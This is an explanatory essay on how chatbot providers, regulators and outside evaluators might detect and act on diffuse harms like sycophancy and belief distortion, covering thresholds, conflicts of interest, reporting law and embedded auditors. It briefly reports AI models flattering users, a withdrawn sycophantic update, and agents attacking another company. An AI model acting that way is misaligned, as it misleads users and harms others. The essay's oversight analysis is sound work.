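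Surveys can reach non-users and people who run their own models, but they depend on honest answers. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which high-school students reported cheating about as often after ChatGPT's release as before it, while the platform's records show study habits changing sharply. They also describe a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. People may be more candid about loneliness than about cheating, but they may not know whether a chatbot has contributed to their loneliness.

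Health statistics cover people whether or not they use a chatbot, but they don't normally record who does. Suppose 10% of people use chatbots heavily, and this raises their risk of depression by a tenth. If they were otherwise like everyone else, total diagnoses would rise by 1%, from 100,000 a year to 101,000. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 300, so the rise would be visible. But a recession or a new screening policy could easily cause the same rise, and the statistics alone would not show whether chatbots were responsible.

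Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Researchers would also vary whether the chatbot gives answers, hints or feedback, and compare the effects on learning. This would provide the missing K₀ and K₁ for the same people whose conversations are on record. It would also measure directly what the ALEKS researchers had to infer from two different groups of students. The results would describe only volunteers, and would reveal nothing about a partner or friend who never agreed to take part.

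## Who sees a signal and what follows from it

Suppose an analyst at a chatbot company finds that, since the last model update, the chatbot has agreed with users without good reason in 30% of relationship conversations, up from 25%. Someone has to check the figure and decide whether the rise matters. If it does, someone has to choose between changing the model, warning users and withdrawing the update. Usually all these people work for the company, and users may never hear about it.

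### From the analyst to a decision

Anthropic has described this path most clearly for misuse, where its Safeguards team receives aggregated data about any violations that a study reveals. A fault in Claude's own replies would not follow this path. Anthropic tests new models on conversations that older ones handled badly, so some findings evidently reach the people who evaluate Claude. But in its account of the 2026 research pilot, Anthropic does not name a team that has to respond when the model is at fault.

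OpenAI has disclosed more about faults in its models, mainly because of the sycophantic update it had to withdraw. It promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch. In October 2025 it said it would also add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. A pattern found among users can therefore become a test for the next model, but neither promise sets a rule for when to change a model already in use.

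Google's *Urania* and the eight markers that Akpinar and colleagues developed at Microsoft show that both companies can study conversations in bulk. The papers present research methods, so they are not evidence of how either company would act on a bad result.

Neither Sharma and colleagues' study nor OpenAI's estimates of distress included a rate at which the company would retrain the model, withdraw it or warn users. Companies do set thresholds for other dangers. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards when models reach specified levels of capability and risk.

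### What a numerical trigger would need

A company could, for example, commit to a review whenever a new model raises the rate of moderate or severe reality distortion potential by 20% in a randomised comparison with the old one. If the old model's rate were the 0.48% found on Claude.ai, the company would need about 89,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day could draw both samples from less than 0.2% of one day's traffic, so a large provider would have enough conversations for this test.

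This rule would still miss a slow deterioration. If eight updates in a row each raised the rate by 10%, all would stay below the limit, but the rate would more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The company would also have to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the rate in the first year of monitoring.

The definition and the classifier would have to stay fixed too, or the company could stay below the limit by redefining the marker.

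The GPT-4o update offers a reasonable argument against relying on numbers. Before the update, the measurements looked good, but some testers had doubts that proved right. A rigid threshold could make such doubts even easier to dismiss. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem by using statistical thresholds only to decide what to review. The same approach would suit chatbots. A high rate would require a review, but a review could still take place when the rate was low.

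### The conflict of interest

The provider holds the conversations, defines the harm, runs the classifier and pays for any correction. It can therefore make a decision that is bad for users even if no one hides anything.

Suppose replacing a model costs C, and the model would otherwise produce N more harmful-looking replies before its planned retirement. A share h of these replies leaves someone worse off, with an average loss of L. Replacing the model is worthwhile for everyone taken together if

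N · h · L > C, or h > C / (N · L)

At the earlier figure of 100,000 occurrences a day over 30 days, N is 3 million. If C is $6 million and L is $100, replacement is worthwhile when more than 2% of the replies do harm. But if the company bears only a tenth of the users' losses, through lawsuits and lost customers, replacement saves it money only when the share exceeds 20%. Between 2% and 20%, users would benefit from a change that the company has a financial reason not to make.

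Conversation records do not reveal h, so the company's staff have to estimate it, and they could easily settle on an estimate that spares the company the expense. The gap is even wider if users enjoy the faulty behaviour, because the company then loses revenue by correcting it.

The same interest can affect the measurement. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. A slightly stricter definition that moved a quarter of these into the moderate group would have lowered the rate to 0.057%. Anthropic published its grading instructions, so others can dispute its definition of severe, but they cannot apply a different one to the same conversations.

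Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite evidence from medicine that industry-funded monitoring can be poor when incentives are wrong. They also warn that a company required to report how much misuse it finds may put less effort into looking for it. The same could happen with diffuse harm, since a company that never builds a classifier for flattery has no flattery rate to report.

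### Why providers deserve some credit

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless published results that make them look bad, such as Anthropic's rate of sycophantic relationship advice and OpenAI's estimates of distress among users. No law required either company to collect most of these figures.

The companies also got bad publicity because of their openness, including the inaccurate reports in Futurism and Windows Central. A competitor that published nothing avoided such headlines.

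Disclosure has other drawbacks, including risks to privacy. Stein and colleagues point out that competitors can use figures on usage by industry, region or purpose to find customers, and that details of misuse can help people copy it. In the research pilot, Anthropic withheld clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards, but shared most of those that described what users were trying to do.

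These are good reasons to limit what companies publish, but the limits also make it impossible to know how representative the published studies are. A company that completed ten studies, half of them with bad results, might publish all five good ones and two of the bad. Readers would then see bad results in 29% of the published studies instead of 50%, and would probably think the company was honest for publishing those two.

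Publishing on a fixed schedule would reduce this problem, because people would notice a missing report. In February 2025, Anthropic planned to update its figures on the use of Claude for work every six months and to release the data for outside review, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A similar schedule for markers of disempowerment would be more informative than an occasional study.

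### What the law requires companies to report

Four sets of rules come closest to covering diffuse harm from chatbots:

| Rule | Who has to report | What they have to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
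| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The number of crisis referrals each year, and how they handle suicidal thoughts |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers of medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

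Suppose the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs doubled over two years, from 0.48% to 0.96%. No single conversation would meet the definition, and the company could not identify anyone whose health the change had damaged, so it would probably have nothing to report. If someone died and a conversation had plausibly contributed, the death could be reportable, but the wider trend would not be.

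Fundamental rights are a partial exception, because discrimination is often visible only in aggregate data. If a recruitment system rejected a growing number of qualified women, the pattern itself could amount to a breach. A chatbot that makes people slightly more certain they are right in a quarrel is harder to fit into any of the four outcomes.

The Act also contains a duty to monitor, which suits slow trends better than the duty to report. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. But high-risk systems are mainly those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and those that form part of regulated products. A general chatbot that gives advice about a marriage is not normally high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems also had not yet begun to apply in late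 2026.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025 and cover the models behind the largest chatbots. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply. The code adds monitoring after release, and signatories must report serious harm to mental health and assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

That is the closest EU rules come to covering the harms in Sharma and colleagues' study. However, the code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model's excessive agreement need not be strategic. A company could treat the doubling in the example as relevant to its risk assessment, but could also reasonably argue that it was not.

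California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, including systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition is broad enough that it may cover some general-purpose chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office must publish the data.

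This is the only one of the four rules that produces a regular count, which could reveal a slow change. But the law as enacted requires an operator to report the number of referrals, not the number of users, so the count could rise just because more people used the chatbot. It could also rise because the operator improved its classifier. And since the count covers only suicidal thoughts, the operator would not have to report the chatbot's growing tendency to flatter users or discourage them from seeing friends.

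In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that claim to treat people, and how to monitor them once they are on sale. The agency had not yet authorised any such device. The maker of an authorised one would have to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, but a gradual loss of contact with friends would not count as a serious injury.

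The FDA could also require follow-up studies, which could measure loneliness directly. That would be much better than reports of individual cases. But whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so these rules mostly wouldn't protect someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot.

### Giving governments usage data

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect data on use as well as on incidents, and link the two. This would let regulators compare the number of complaints with the total amount of use, which they can't do with complaints alone.

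Stein and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary requests. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, which could be a model for regular data on AI use. But the most cooperative companies may volunteer the most information, so the regulator may learn least about the others. A 2017 British law lets the same office require businesses to answer surveys, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI.

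Several of the data points they propose would help with diffuse harm, although each has a drawback:

| Data to request | Possible use | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users and total volume of use | Turning counts of complaints into rates | Too coarse to show what people discuss |
| Purpose of each request, such as therapy | Finding out how many people are exposed to a particular risk | Commercially sensitive |
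| Use by region | Comparing regions with different levels of use | Commercially sensitive, and regions differ in many other ways |
| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Studying sycophancy and over-reliance | Privacy, and people who consent may differ from those who refuse |

Only the last row would let a regulator measure how the chatbot behaves. Alternatively, the regulator could publish a fixed classifier and require companies to run it every month on a random sample of conversations and report the share it flags. Companies would keep the conversations, but the regulator would define what is counted. Using a single classifier would also make companies' figures easier to compare, although its accuracy might vary between chatbots.

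Stein and colleagues also warn against promising companies complete confidentiality, because regulators elsewhere that made this promise have faced conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A regulator could keep the details secret and still publish the monthly rate.

### Letting researchers choose the questions

Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave outside researchers more freedom than a company's own publications allow. According to the appendix to its report, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, details that would help people break its rules, and accuracy, so the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described the method and released the same aggregated data to the public.

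One result shows why questions from outside researchers matter. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Bad answers could therefore have serious effects more often than that research implied, though the finding does not show that anyone was harmed.

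The independence had limits. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted and paid for every run, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what data to share. It excluded business and API customers. These choices are understandable in a pilot, and the company explains them openly, but it would not have invited a hostile researcher. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, and has not yet decided whether it can expand it.

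The pilot collected no information about how users fared after their conversations. Anthropic's interviews with users could supply some of it. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic allows itself to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and to compare their answers across interviews. It may also share interview data with outside researchers. If the interviews asked regularly about loneliness or regret, researchers could start to connect changes in people's lives with changes in how they use Claude.

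### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor checks the company's claims. This can require access to private material, but it doesn't always require reading users' conversations. For example, an auditor could write 300 conversations that clearly show a marker and secretly add them to the data the classifier processes. If the classifier flagged 270, its sensitivity on such cases would be 90%, give or take about three percentage points. Invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so this test would catch a badly broken classifier more reliably than a slightly biased one.

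In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much closer outside scrutiny. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, evaluators would have lasting, employee-like access, report incidents and check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

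Such evaluators may not see how the public uses a chatbot. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says customer data remains off limits, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists user data among the few things that Anthropic staff may not share with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only as something Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. METR therefore probably can't read conversations, though it may be able to see aggregated results, as it did in the research pilot.

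Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot block their publication, and METR can object to a redaction publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But another passage, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limits the initial assessments to models during training and internal use, so they don't cover how ChatGPT affects its hundreds of millions of users.

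Critics doubt that the arrangement fulfils Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they can speak to. Under Apollo's terms, it can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm a point, which is some protection, but readers would not know what the point was.

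Anyone given access to usage data also needs time to study it. Three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Anyone examining millions of conversations would also depend on models, and would have to check the models' work for errors before trusting the results.

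The evaluators also focus on other risks. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to November 2026, includes reviews of how Anthropic handles misaligned models and automated research, but none of how chatbots affect users' well-being. Mandatory testing would not change this if it followed Amodei's proposal of June 2026, which would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could block a dangerous model, but a model that agreed with users slightly too often would fall outside all four areas.

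An embedded evaluator could examine much of what happens to a signal without reading any conversations. The evaluator could ask for a list of every completed study of diffuse harm and compare it with the published ones, check whether the definitions changed after a bad result, and find out who received the analyst's report about the rise from 25% to 30% and what they did about it.
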